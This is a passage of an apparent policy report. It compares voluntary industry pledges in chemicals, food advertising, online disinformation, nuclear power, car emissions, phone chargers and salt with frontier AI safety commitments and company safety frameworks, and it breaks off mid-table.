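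The 2005 change to Responsible Care is a cleaner experiment, but it tests outside audits rather than shared criteria. It suggests that adding an audit to a management standard does little to reduce emissions if each company still sets its own goals. It can't show what effect the same audit would have had if all members had shared a common limit.

The evidence on sanctions is even weaker. King and Lenox concluded that Responsible Care needed penalties, which "informed outsiders" might have to impose. Their findings are consistent with this, but the programme also lacked a common target, and either gap could have caused it to fail. The distributors' programme did expel companies, but nobody had studied its effects when Nash called for such research. Theory most favours a combination of setting every company the same numerical target, sending an independent inspector to check it and penalising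 companies that miss it, but none of the seven programmes did all three.

A common measure did allow researchers to find out that some of these programmes were achieving little. That measure came from a law and covered non-members as well. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, where companies don't have to report their performance in comparable units.

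## Case histories: industries that added common criteria later

Some industries made a promise first and agreed on common criteria for it years later. We can compare the same companies before and after the change, which avoids some of the selection effects in comparisons of members with non-members. But companies rarely agree on common criteria without a shock such as an accident or a government proposal, and the shock may change their conduct by itself.

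### Food advertising to children

The Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI) began in the United States in 2006 under the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business association. Food companies and restaurant chains that joined promised to advertise only healthier products to young children. According to BBB National Programs, which now runs the initiative, each participant at first used its own nutrition criteria to decide which products were healthier.

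When companies set their own criteria, the same product could pass one rule and fail another. A hypothetical breakfast cereal with 11 grams of sugar in a 120-calorie serving would pass a company rule that allows 12 grams per serving. It would fail a rule that limits sugar to a quarter of calories, because 11 grams of sugar supply about 44 calories, or 37 percent of the total. Both rules sound reasonable, and a company that sells this cereal will prefer the first.

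Many companies joined, but the products they advertised showed limited improvement, according to *Nutrition Recommendations and the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative's 2014 Approved Food and Beverage Product List*, which cites earlier research.

In 2011 four federal agencies proposed nutrition guidelines for food marketed to children. The CFBAI told the agencies that the guidelines were "unworkable and unrealistic" and offered uniform criteria as the alternative. MediaPost's *Industry Unveils New Marketing-to-Kids Standards* also treated the new criteria as a response to the agencies. The agencies never finalised their proposal. This resembles the pre-emption that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled, except that the government guidelines would also have been voluntary.

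The uniform criteria divided food into ten categories, each with its own limits, so cereals, peanut butter and dairy products had to meet different limits (Food Ingredients First, *US Industry Forms Agreement on Child-Directed Food Advertising*). Baking Business reported that, by the initiative's own count, one in three products that members were then advertising to children did not meet the new criteria. The companies had until the end of 2013 to change the recipes or stop the advertisements.

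Under its private rules, each company had judged its own products healthy enough for children, but a third of those products failed the common criteria that the companies then wrote together. The other two thirds already passed, so members could adopt the criteria without changing most of what they advertised.

Separate limits for each category let very different companies sign the same pledge. The drawback is that a product only has to meet the limits for its own category. A sweet snack can meet the limits for sweet snacks, but that doesn't help a child who eats it instead of an apple.

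The initiative announced stricter criteria in 2018 and applied them from January 2020. According to National Law Review, 18 companies took part, and the changes included tighter limits on sodium and added sugar. *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, an evaluation covering 2017 to 2021, found that approved yogurts, sweet snacks and savoury snacks had improved on calories or on nutrients such as sugar and salt. The approved drinks were better overall, and by 2020 the only ones with added sugar were milk products. But the criteria still allowed companies to advertise nutritionally poor products on children's channels.

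These findings concern a tightening of criteria the companies already shared, so they are weak evidence about the earlier switch from each company's own rules to common ones. The Food and Drug Administration had also revised its labelling rules in 2016, which may have given manufacturers a separate reason to change their recipes.

Besides nutrition, the definition depends on which advertising counts. The promise covers advertising "primarily directed" to children, which at first meant those under 12 and now means those under 13, according to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agencies had wanted a broader definition of child-directed marketing, which the initiative called vague. The choice of definition can matter more than a small change in a sugar limit. Suppose a programme counts as child-directed when children make up at least 30 percent of its audience. A cartoon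 with 200,000 viewers, 60 percent of them children, is covered and reaches 120,000 children. A family talent show with five million viewers, 20 percent of them children, is not covered and reaches a million. A company could therefore keep its promise and still advertise its least healthy products to most children.

### Disinformation on online platforms

The companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018 had no shared measure like the grams of sugar in a nutrition rule, which any laboratory can check. The first signatories were Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several trade associations for platforms and advertisers, and Microsoft joined in 2019. A social network, a browser maker and an association of advertisers have few activities in common, so the code let each signatory choose which of the 15 commitments to accept, based on the services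 it provided. The commitments covered five areas, including political advertising, fake accounts and access to data for researchers.

The European Commission asked ERGA, a group of Europe's national broadcasting regulators, to help it check whether the signatories were keeping their promises. The regulators first examined political advertising in 16 countries around the European elections of May 2019. ERGA (2019) named the lack of detailed raw data as the main problem. The platforms had published monthly reports, but regulators could not verify their contents.

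ERGA (2020) repeated the complaint in a fuller review and added others. The platforms assessed themselves, and nobody could independently verify their accounts. They generally gave totals for the whole EU, although disinformation depends heavily on language and local politics. A platform could employ hundreds of moderators who read German and none who read Latvian, and an EU total wouldn't show the difference. Definitions and procedures also differed between platforms, and the commitments were general enough that a signatory could carry them out partially or not at all.

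The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) drew on the platforms' own reports, ERGA's findings and a study by an outside consultancy. According to Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the Commission valued the code as a framework for dialogue but found no relevant performance indicators, no shared definitions and no data that would allow an independent evaluation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists "inauthentic behaviour", "malicious bots" and "issue-based advertising" among the terms that had no uniform definition.

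Still, *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020) found that the first code had prompted progress, most notably in making political advertising more transparent, though its self-regulatory design and lack of enforcement limited what it could achieve. Regulators had also watched political advertising most closely, with monthly reports before an election. That attention may explain the progress at least as well as the wording of the commitment does.

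ERGA recommended the same obligations for every platform, with allowance for their differences "whenever possible". It also wanted precise definitions, measurable indicators and a legal backstop. In 2022 the signatories adopted a stronger code with common indicators for reporting what they had done.

Common indicators were probably not enough to make the platforms' figures comparable. An indicator can require every platform to report how many misleading posts it removed, but each platform still decides under its own policy which posts count as misleading. Suppose two platforms of the same size each carry 1,000 false posts about an election. One has a broad policy and removes 800 of them, while the other has a narrow policy and removes 200. A reader who treats removals as a measure of effort will think the first platform is doing four times as well, while one who treats them as a measure of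 how much disinformation a platform carries will think it is doing four times as badly. The removal figures alone would not show either reader that both platforms carried the same number of false posts.

Fake accounts raise a similar difficulty. If one platform counts every account it blocks at registration and another counts only accounts that had begun to post, the first may report ten times as many removals for the same work. To compare them, a regulator would need common definitions, an estimate of how many fake accounts each platform missed, and enough raw data to check both. Common indicators make these questions easier to ask because every platform has to report the same items, but each platform can still apply its own criteria when it answers.

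Twitter left the code in 2023, so the comparison no longer includes its figures. Common criteria bind only the companies that stay, and a member that dislikes them can still walk away, as Ecover did from the EU's eco-label. Twitter remained subject to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to public debate, whether or not they have signed a voluntary code.

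The EU's disinformation code has had a formal place under the Digital Services Act since 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but large platforms must pay for yearly independent audits, which also cover commitments they have made under such codes. The EU has also linked its code for general-purpose AI to a law. For disinformation, common indicators, a binding law and outside audits arrived within about three years of each other. Even if the platforms' conduct improved over that time, it would be hard to tell which of the three caused the improvement.

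### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities went much further than either of these industries. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to go beyond federal rules and to write and enforce its own "standards of excellence". The utilities that owned nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted 55 such utilities.

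*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gave the first detailed history of what followed. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owner of the best. The utilities also acted on this risk outside INPO. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge, and Trout reports that the other plant owners pressed the two to settle.

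#### One set of criteria

INPO and the utilities jointly write performance objectives and criteria for areas such as operations, maintenance, training and radiation protection. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes them as broad statements that often go beyond the law. They prescribe results and let each utility choose the means. They are written without regard to any one member's circumstances, such as an agreement with a labour union, and a utility has to remove any such obstacle to meeting them.

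A team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. It includes staff from other utilities, who know from their own work where problems tend to go unnoticed. The team watches the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. The plant then receives a report of its strengths and weaknesses and must commit to specific corrections, which the next team checks.

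Inspection would have been little use to a utility that did not know how to improve, so INPO also circulates reports on accidents and near misses, lends experts and evaluates training programmes. An independent board then decides whether to accredit the programmes. In 2006 the utilities supplied more than 600 people for INPO's short assignments, and these people learned how other plants did things and took the knowledge home. INPO gives weak members help as well as bad reports, which few of the environmental programmes did.

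#### Ratings and pressure

Since the 1980s INPO has also given each plant an overall grade. The grades developed into a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO tells the utility's chief executive the grade privately at the end of the visit. In 2007 INPO reported that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

The grade is kept from the public but shared with other chief executives. They see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session at a yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. Chief executives can move money and staff to a failing plant,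 and a low rank embarrasses them in front of colleagues whose companies they are endangering.

If embarrassment fails, INPO can take its concerns to the utility's board and, as a last step, suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would have been serious because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and reads the evaluation reports. Trout adds that the inspections now affect premiums. He works for a company that sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in arguing that insurers can make an industry safer, but INPO describes the same link.

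Common criteria make this pressure possible. If each company wrote its own rules, a chief executive ranked last could say that the others were using easier ones. Instead, every plant faces the same test, which the utilities helped to write.

Some evidence suggests that the results are meaningful. Trout cites data on another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers badly engineered. Its assessments correlate with INPO's safety index and with the federal regulator's reports.

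#### What improved, and why

INPO's own figures show a large improvement.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output that a typical plant produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | One seventh as high |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | High | One seventh as high |

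A reactor that keeps breaking down is unprofitable and raises safety concerns, though a plant's output is not a measure of its safety. Much of what INPO asked of nuclear utilities also helped them sell more electricity, which gives them an advantage over companies whose safety spending brings no extra sales.

The figures do not measure how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Every utility joined, so there was no selection effect, but there was also no group of American non-members to compare with them. Other things changed too, as Three Mile Island brought a regulatory backlash and utilities replaced ageing equipment such as steam generators. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power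 and finance, treat INPO as one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success.

Researchers can't use the plant ratings to measure progress over 20 years either, because INPO raised its standards as plants improved. The number of plants in the top two grades stayed about the same. Raising the standards does encourage good plants to keep working.

Common criteria also missed some problems. In 2002, after INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO attributed the problem partly to a poor safety culture, in which the plant's managers and staff had not put safety first. It published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004 and added them to its criteria in 2005. The revised criteria allowed all the plants to learn from the failure at Davis-Besse, but they had all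 used the earlier criteria too.

#### Secrecy and the federal regulator

INPO's critics object most to its secrecy. Public Citizen's Critical Mass project, an anti-nuclear group, obtained what it said were confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that INPO had listed 35 problems with training and qualifications, while the NRC had addressed only 13. Nobody outside the group could confirm that the reports were genuine. The NRC replied that INPO looked at more than safety and so would find more faults, and the critics answered that badly trained operators are a safety problem.

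Critics' larger worry was that the government had handed regulation over to the nuclear industry. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had cut its special inspections of plant management from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. Over two years it had also decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities, although the public might not have known about the problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish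 such notices regardless.

INPO told the auditors that publicity would make plant staff less open with inspectors, and that a utility afraid of criticism might aim only to satisfy the rules. This is plausible, since a plant has more reason to hide its faults if its grade will be published. But keeping grades private means that the public has to trust an organisation whose board consists of executives from the companies it grades.

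Private pressure can also be slow. A chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records that in December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and called the problems longstanding. The next year a federal inspector saw an operator there dozing at the controls.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, and in at least one case it relied on the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence. According to Trout, who draws on Rees, INPO brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC. A utility that ignores its peers therefore still has to worry about what they might tell the government. Rees and a co-author later argued that the constant threat of stricter regulation was crucial to sustaining the industry's self-regulation.

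## Case histories: pledges that had common criteria from the start

European carmakers, phone manufacturers and British food companies made pledges that had a common definition, measure and threshold from early on. None of these companies faced anything like INPO's inspections. If shared criteria are enough to make a pledge work, these should have worked.

### Car emissions in Europe

In the mid-1990s the EU wanted the average new car to emit no more than 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The average in 1995 was 186 grams. The European Parliament called for legal limits, but the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, chose to negotiate. In June 1998 the Commission told Parliament that it would consider a law if the talks failed. A month later the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised an average of 140 grams by 2008, according to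 the Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998). The Japanese and Korean associations then made the same promise for 2009.

The pledge covered new passenger cars sold in the EU and specified the official laboratory test. This mattered because the EU had recently changed the test, and the new version raised CO2 figures by an average of 9 percent although the cars emitted no more on the road. A car that scored 140 grams on the new test would have scored about 128 on the old one. If the pledge had not named the test, its requirement would have been uncertain by about 12 grams.

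The table compares ACEA's average with a steady path from the 1995 level to the target. The figures up to 2000 come from the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006), and the later ones from its *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Steady path to 140 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
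| 1995 | 185 | 185 |
| 1998 | 178 | 175 |
| 2000 | 169 | 168 |
| 2002 | 164 | 161 |
| 2004 | 161 | 154 |
| 2006 | 160 | 147 |
| 2008 | 152 | 140 |

The carmakers stayed nearly on schedule until 2000, cutting about 3 grams a year, and then slowed to half that pace. In 2008 they missed the target by 12.3 grams, having made nearly three quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came within 3 grams of the target in 2009, but by then a recession had changed which cars people bought.

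It is hard to say how much of the reduction the pledge caused. Petrol prices in the EU's older member states rose by 74 percent between 1995 and 2005, which gave buyers another reason to want efficient cars. Many governments also taxed diesel fuel lightly, and diesel cars, which emit less CO2 per kilometre, grew to about half of new sales. Carmakers used some of their engineering progress for purposes other than cutting emissions. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007) found that ACEA's cars had become 15 percent heavier and 28 percent more powerful since 1995.

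The pledge also had an interim threshold, but it was too lenient to give much warning. ACEA expected an average of 165 to 170 grams in 2003, and said that this estimate was not a commitment. Steady progress toward the target required 157 grams by then. ACEA reached its expected range three years early, so it passed the interim check while falling behind. As late as August 2006, the Commission concluded that all three associations had met their obligations so far. In the same document, it calculated that ACEA now had to cut emissions by 3.3 percent a year, though it had recently managed only 1.2 percent.

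### A target that belonged to nobody

Eleven companies had agreed to "make every endeavour" to contribute to the average, but nobody had divided the work among them. Under the pledge, the Commission's official reports would not mention individual companies' results, to avoid distorting competition. The public could see that the industry was falling behind, but not which companies were responsible.

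In 2006 the campaign group T&E bought sales data and published the results itself in *How Clean is Your Car Brand?* The report assumed that each brand should reach 140 grams on its own and calculated the cut each should have made by 2005. Only three of the 20 largest brands were on track. The last column below shows how much of that cut each brand had made.

| Brand | 1997 (g/km) | 2005 (g/km) | Cut in grams | Cut in percent | Share of interim cut achieved |
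|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 169 | 139 | 30 | 18% | 140% |
| Renault | 173 | 149 | 25 | 14% | 100% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 223 | 185 | 38 | 17% | 59% |
| Volkswagen | 170 | 159 | 11 | 6% | 48% |
| BMW | 216 | 192 | 23 | 11% | 40% |

By T&E's rule, Mercedes-Benz was far behind. But it had cut emissions by more grams than any other brand in the ranking, and by a larger percentage than any except Fiat. Volkswagen had cut much less but still sold cleaner cars than Mercedes-Benz. An executive at either company could have argued that others should do more without contradicting the pledge, because the companies shared a measure and an industry-wide threshold but had no rule for determining each company's share.

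Carmakers also had a strong incentive to free ride. If a carmaker with 10 percent of sales cut its own average by 10 grams, the industry's average would fall by only one gram. The research group ICCT blames the slow progress on the lack of any binding division of the cuts among companies.

In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission also said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target, unless the causes were beyond ACEA's control. ACEA argued in December 2006 that the causes were beyond its control. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, it blamed recycling rules, poor car sales and customers' weak interest in saving energy.

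In February 2007, the European Commission wrote in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and announced a law, which the EU adopted in April 2009.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for the industry but gave every manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars, so if a company sold heavier cars, its cars could emit more on average. The Commission had to publish each company's target and result every year and fine those that missed. Until 2018 the fine was €5 per car for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would owe €235 million. From 2019 every gram over the target cost €95 per car, so the same miss would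 cost €475 million.

The law made other allowances for differences between companies, whereas the pledge had not specified what each company should do. Manufacturers could form a pool and meet a target together, as long as one of them took responsibility for any fine. Those that sold fewer than 10,000 cars a year in the EU could apply for a target suited to their technology. Those that sold up to 300,000 could ask for a target 25 percent below their 2007 emissions.

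Average emissions from new cars in the EU fell by about 1.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2006, and by about 3.3 percent a year over the next three years. The Commission thought manufacturers might have begun to prepare for the law, but also credited the recession and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. The figures are consistent with the law having worked better than the pledge, but they cover too few years, and too unusual ones, to show that it did.

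### Phone chargers

Before 2009, mobile phones in Europe used more than 30 types of charger, and most phones worked only with their own. The European Commission (2009) said in a press release that it had asked the industry for a voluntary solution "so as to avoid legislation". Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes mobile phone makers commitment to provide common charger* reported that ten companies with about 90 percent of the market agreed in June 2009 to make their phones work with a common Micro-USB charger. EUbusiness later counted 14 signatories.

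The *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009) set precise criteria. A technical annex limited the current that could leak from a charger to 90 millionths of an amp. European standards then incorporated the specifications, so the pledge had a harmonised standard, which few voluntary commitments have.

But the agreement also let companies comply by using an adapter. Apple, which used its own connector, signed. Its spokesman said of the connector at the time that the initiative "will not require us to change it", according to techpartner.news' *Apple agrees to industry standard mobile phone charger*.

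In 2012 Apple introduced the iPhone 5 with a new connector, Lightning, that fitted neither the common charger nor Apple's older accessories. To use the common charger, customers had to buy an adapter for about €20. According to an internal briefing by the European Commission (2012), the Commission responded to complaints by saying that Apple complied with the agreement because its phones could be charged through the adapter, and that the Commission could not interfere with a company's prices. The agreement's definition of a compatible phone was clear but flawed, because it included phones that didn't fit the charger without an adapter.

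Even so, a European Commission note (2021) credits the agreement with reducing more than 30 charging systems to two, Apple's and the USB system used by everyone else. The agreement may deserve only part of the credit, because the phone makers may have promised something they were about to do anyway. The Register's *EU plays catch up on mobile single charger standard* (2009) pointed out that the industry had settled on Micro-USB 18 months earlier, and that China had called for it in 2006.

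The phone makers' pledge was also easier to keep than the carmakers'. A phone maker that adopts the plug its competitors use can buy cheaper parts, and its customers can borrow friends' chargers. Once most of the industry has switched, a company has little to gain from a different plug unless it sells accessories that depend on it, as Apple did. A carmaker had no comparable reason to follow a rival that cut its emissions.

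The agreement expired in 2014. RPA's *Common charger 2.0* (2019) describes how the Commission then tried to arrange another, and tried again in 2018. A 2014 EU law on radio equipment had already allowed the Commission to regulate chargers, but the industry association DigitalEurope (2014) stressed that the law did not require it to. Meanwhile, the industry was replacing Micro-USB with the newer USB-C connector, and Apple kept Lightning. The Commission concluded that the voluntary approach had failed to produce a common solution and began to assess other options.

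A 2022 EU law requires phones and many other portable devices to have a USB-C socket. It has applied to new phones since the end of 2024. The socket has to be on the device itself, so a company can no longer comply by selling an adapter.

### Salt in British food

Most of the salt people eat is already in their food when they buy it, so a government that wants them to eat less has to persuade manufacturers to change their recipes. In 2003 Britain's Food Standards Agency set a goal of cutting average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010 to reduce heart disease and strokes. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* describes a strategy that included voluntary agreements with food companies and better labelling.

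*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* recounts that the agency consulted the industry and then published salt targets in 2006 for 85 types of food in 30 categories. As in the American food advertising initiative, a baker and a maker of breakfast cereals each had targets suited to their products. The targets also applied to each company individually, unlike the carmakers' collective average. Anyone who knew how much salt a company put in its biscuits could compare that amount with the target for biscuits.

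The agency checked progress with a database of the salt in processed foods and with national surveys that measured the salt in people's urine over 24 hours. Because most of the salt people eat leaves the body in urine, the surveys showed how much salt people had actually eaten, whatever companies reported about their recipes.

Between 2004 and 2011, salt levels fell by 57 percent in breakfast cereals and by 25 percent in sweet biscuits. These are large changes for a programme without legal limits. But the agency was also running an advertising campaign, and the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34 to 43 percent. So some of the fall in salt intake may have come from people choosing different food, and companies may have made some of their changes in response to those customers.

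Studies that credit the whole decline in salt intake to government policy probably overstate its effect. *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies* (Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues, 2017) compared England under the actual policies with an imaginary England in which people kept eating as much salt as in 2003. This is a reasonable way to estimate the health benefits of eating less salt, but it can't show how much salt people would have eaten without the pledges.

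Total salt intake also fell much less than the changes in individual foods suggest. It fell by 1 gram a day between 2000 and 2018, according to a study cited in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*. The original goal was a fall of 3.5 grams by 2010.

In 2011, after a change of government, salt reduction became part of the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies made voluntary health pledges with weaker oversight. Because companies still had salt targets, this change comes closer than most to isolating the effect of oversight. Laverty and colleagues (2019) estimated that salt intake fell more slowly after the deal began.

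Blaming the deal for the slowdown means assuming that intake would otherwise have kept falling at the earlier rate, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Companies tend to make the cheapest changes first, and some could not have repeated their early cuts. Cereal makers, for example, had already removed 57 percent of the salt, so they could not remove that much again. The surveys also take place only every few years, so a change in the trend depends on a small number of measurements. Weaker oversight is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but we can't distinguish its effect from that of the growing difficulty of the task by looking at the trend in intake.

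### How governments responded

| | Car emissions | Phone chargers | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the government to change course | The industry was clearly going to miss its target | Attempts to renew the agreement failed | A new government took office |
| What it did | Passed a law in 2009 | Passed a law in 2022 | Loosened oversight in 2011 and later set new targets |
| Time from the pledge to the response | 11 years | 13 years | 5 years |
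| What carried over | The definition of new cars and the monitoring system | The idea of a common connector, but not the connector itself | Targets for salt in food |

Both EU laws changed the part of the pledge that had let individual companies avoid the work. The car law replaced a collective target with one for each manufacturer, and the charger law removed the adapter option. Both weaknesses were visible from the start, since the carmakers' promise of anonymity was in the 1998 text and Apple announced its intentions when it signed. The Commission could have objected at the time, but the companies might have refused to sign.

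The salt programme had no such obvious gap, and the government's response had less to do with how well the pledge was working. A government can weaken a voluntary programme without repealing anything, by giving it less attention. The threat of a law is also less believable when the government prefers working with companies to regulating them.

The car agreement did contribute to the 2009 law. In 1998 the EU had no system of its own for tracking the emissions of new cars. It created one in 2000, partly to monitor the pledge, and the law built on that system. However, the EU could have created the system without a pledge, because it was itself a legal requirement on governments. From 2002 the official data were good enough to replace the industry's own. The need to develop a measure therefore justifies a delay of about four years, but the law came eleven years after the pledge and did not apply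 to all of a manufacturer's new cars until 2015.

The charger agreement left less for legislators to reuse. By the time the EU legislated, the industry had moved on from Micro-USB, so the law needed a different technical standard. The long wait probably did consumers little harm, since most phones already shared a connector. Delay did more harm with cars, because they stay on the road for many years. A car that emits 12 grams of CO2 per kilometre more than promised produces an extra 1.8 tonnes over a lifetime of 150,000 kilometres.

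## What the frontier AI commitments say, and how far company frameworks differ

The AI companies that made pledges in 2023 and 2024 mostly promised to follow certain practices, and each company decides for itself how far to take them. The European carmakers had promised to reach a set number of grams of CO2 per kilometre on a named laboratory test.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first set of commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including the chip designer Nvidia and the software companies Adobe and Salesforce, made the same eight commitments in September.

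| Commitment | What each company decides for itself |
|---|---|
| Have people inside and outside the company try to make models do harm ("red-teaming") | How long to test, and which results should stop a release |
| Share information about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | What to share, and how soon |
| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | How strong the protection must be |
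| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | What to offer them |
| Help users tell whether sound or images came from AI | How reliable the method must be |
| Publish what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for | How much detail to give |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | How much to spend |
| Use frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges | Which challenges, and what counts as helping |

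Each commitment partly defines what the company will do, but none includes a common measure or threshold. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies also did not explain how test results would affect their decisions to release models.

The July commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The September version instead compared a new model with the most advanced one the same company had produced. If the industry's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, and a company whose best model scores 60 builds one that scores 80, only the September wording would cover the new model.

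The change made sense, because the July wording might never have applied to a company that was well behind the leaders. But as a result, companies with the same eight commitments had promised to test different sets of models. Neither version explained how to measure overall power. The word "current" was also unclear. The first version covered most of the leading models that followed if "current" meant July 2023, but only models more powerful than every competitor's if it meant the day of release.

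### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies restated the eight White House practices in shorter form and promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), a company agrees to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains which safeguards will keep the risk below them, and monitors how close each model is to breaching them. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or release the model at all.

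Each company sets its own threshold, which weakens that last promise. It can base the threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards around the model or the setting in which people will use it, so two companies may set thresholds for quite different things. A company should explain how it chose its thresholds and take advice from its home government "as appropriate". It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text doesn't name anyone to do this. Companies only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

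| Part of shared criteria | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partial: a list of practices, with a different scope in each round | Partial: a definition of frontier AI and a list of what a framework must cover, but no definition of a severe risk |
| Measure | None | None |
| Threshold | None | Each company sets its own |

At the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop the shared risk thresholds that frontier AI lacked, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

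Whether a company published a framework on time is the only part of the Seoul pledge that anyone can easily check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

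### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original framework as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Most other frameworks follow a similar pattern.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks and looks for nine elements in each.

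| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

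Six of the frameworks contained all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's contained only four. Some of the elements that every company included are among the easiest to promise. For example, a process for updating a document commits a company to very little. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, though the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold.

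The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Eleven of the 12 mention biological weapons or a closely related risk, but only six mention AI that automates AI research. Coverage can differ even between one company's documents. OpenAI's main framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, while its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

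### Four rules on biological weapons

Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, so the subject is a good test of how much they have in common. The table compares four companies' rules. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the other two from METR's extracts.

| Framework | Trigger | Test | Required response |
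|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Level 1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Level 2: with the model, a well-funded team can create and deploy a new kind of weapon without a world-leading specialist | No particular test fixed in advance. Anthropic publishes its evidence every three to six months, and two senior officers decide | Level 1: keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones, including filters and access controls. Level 2: extend them to more uses and advise policymakers |
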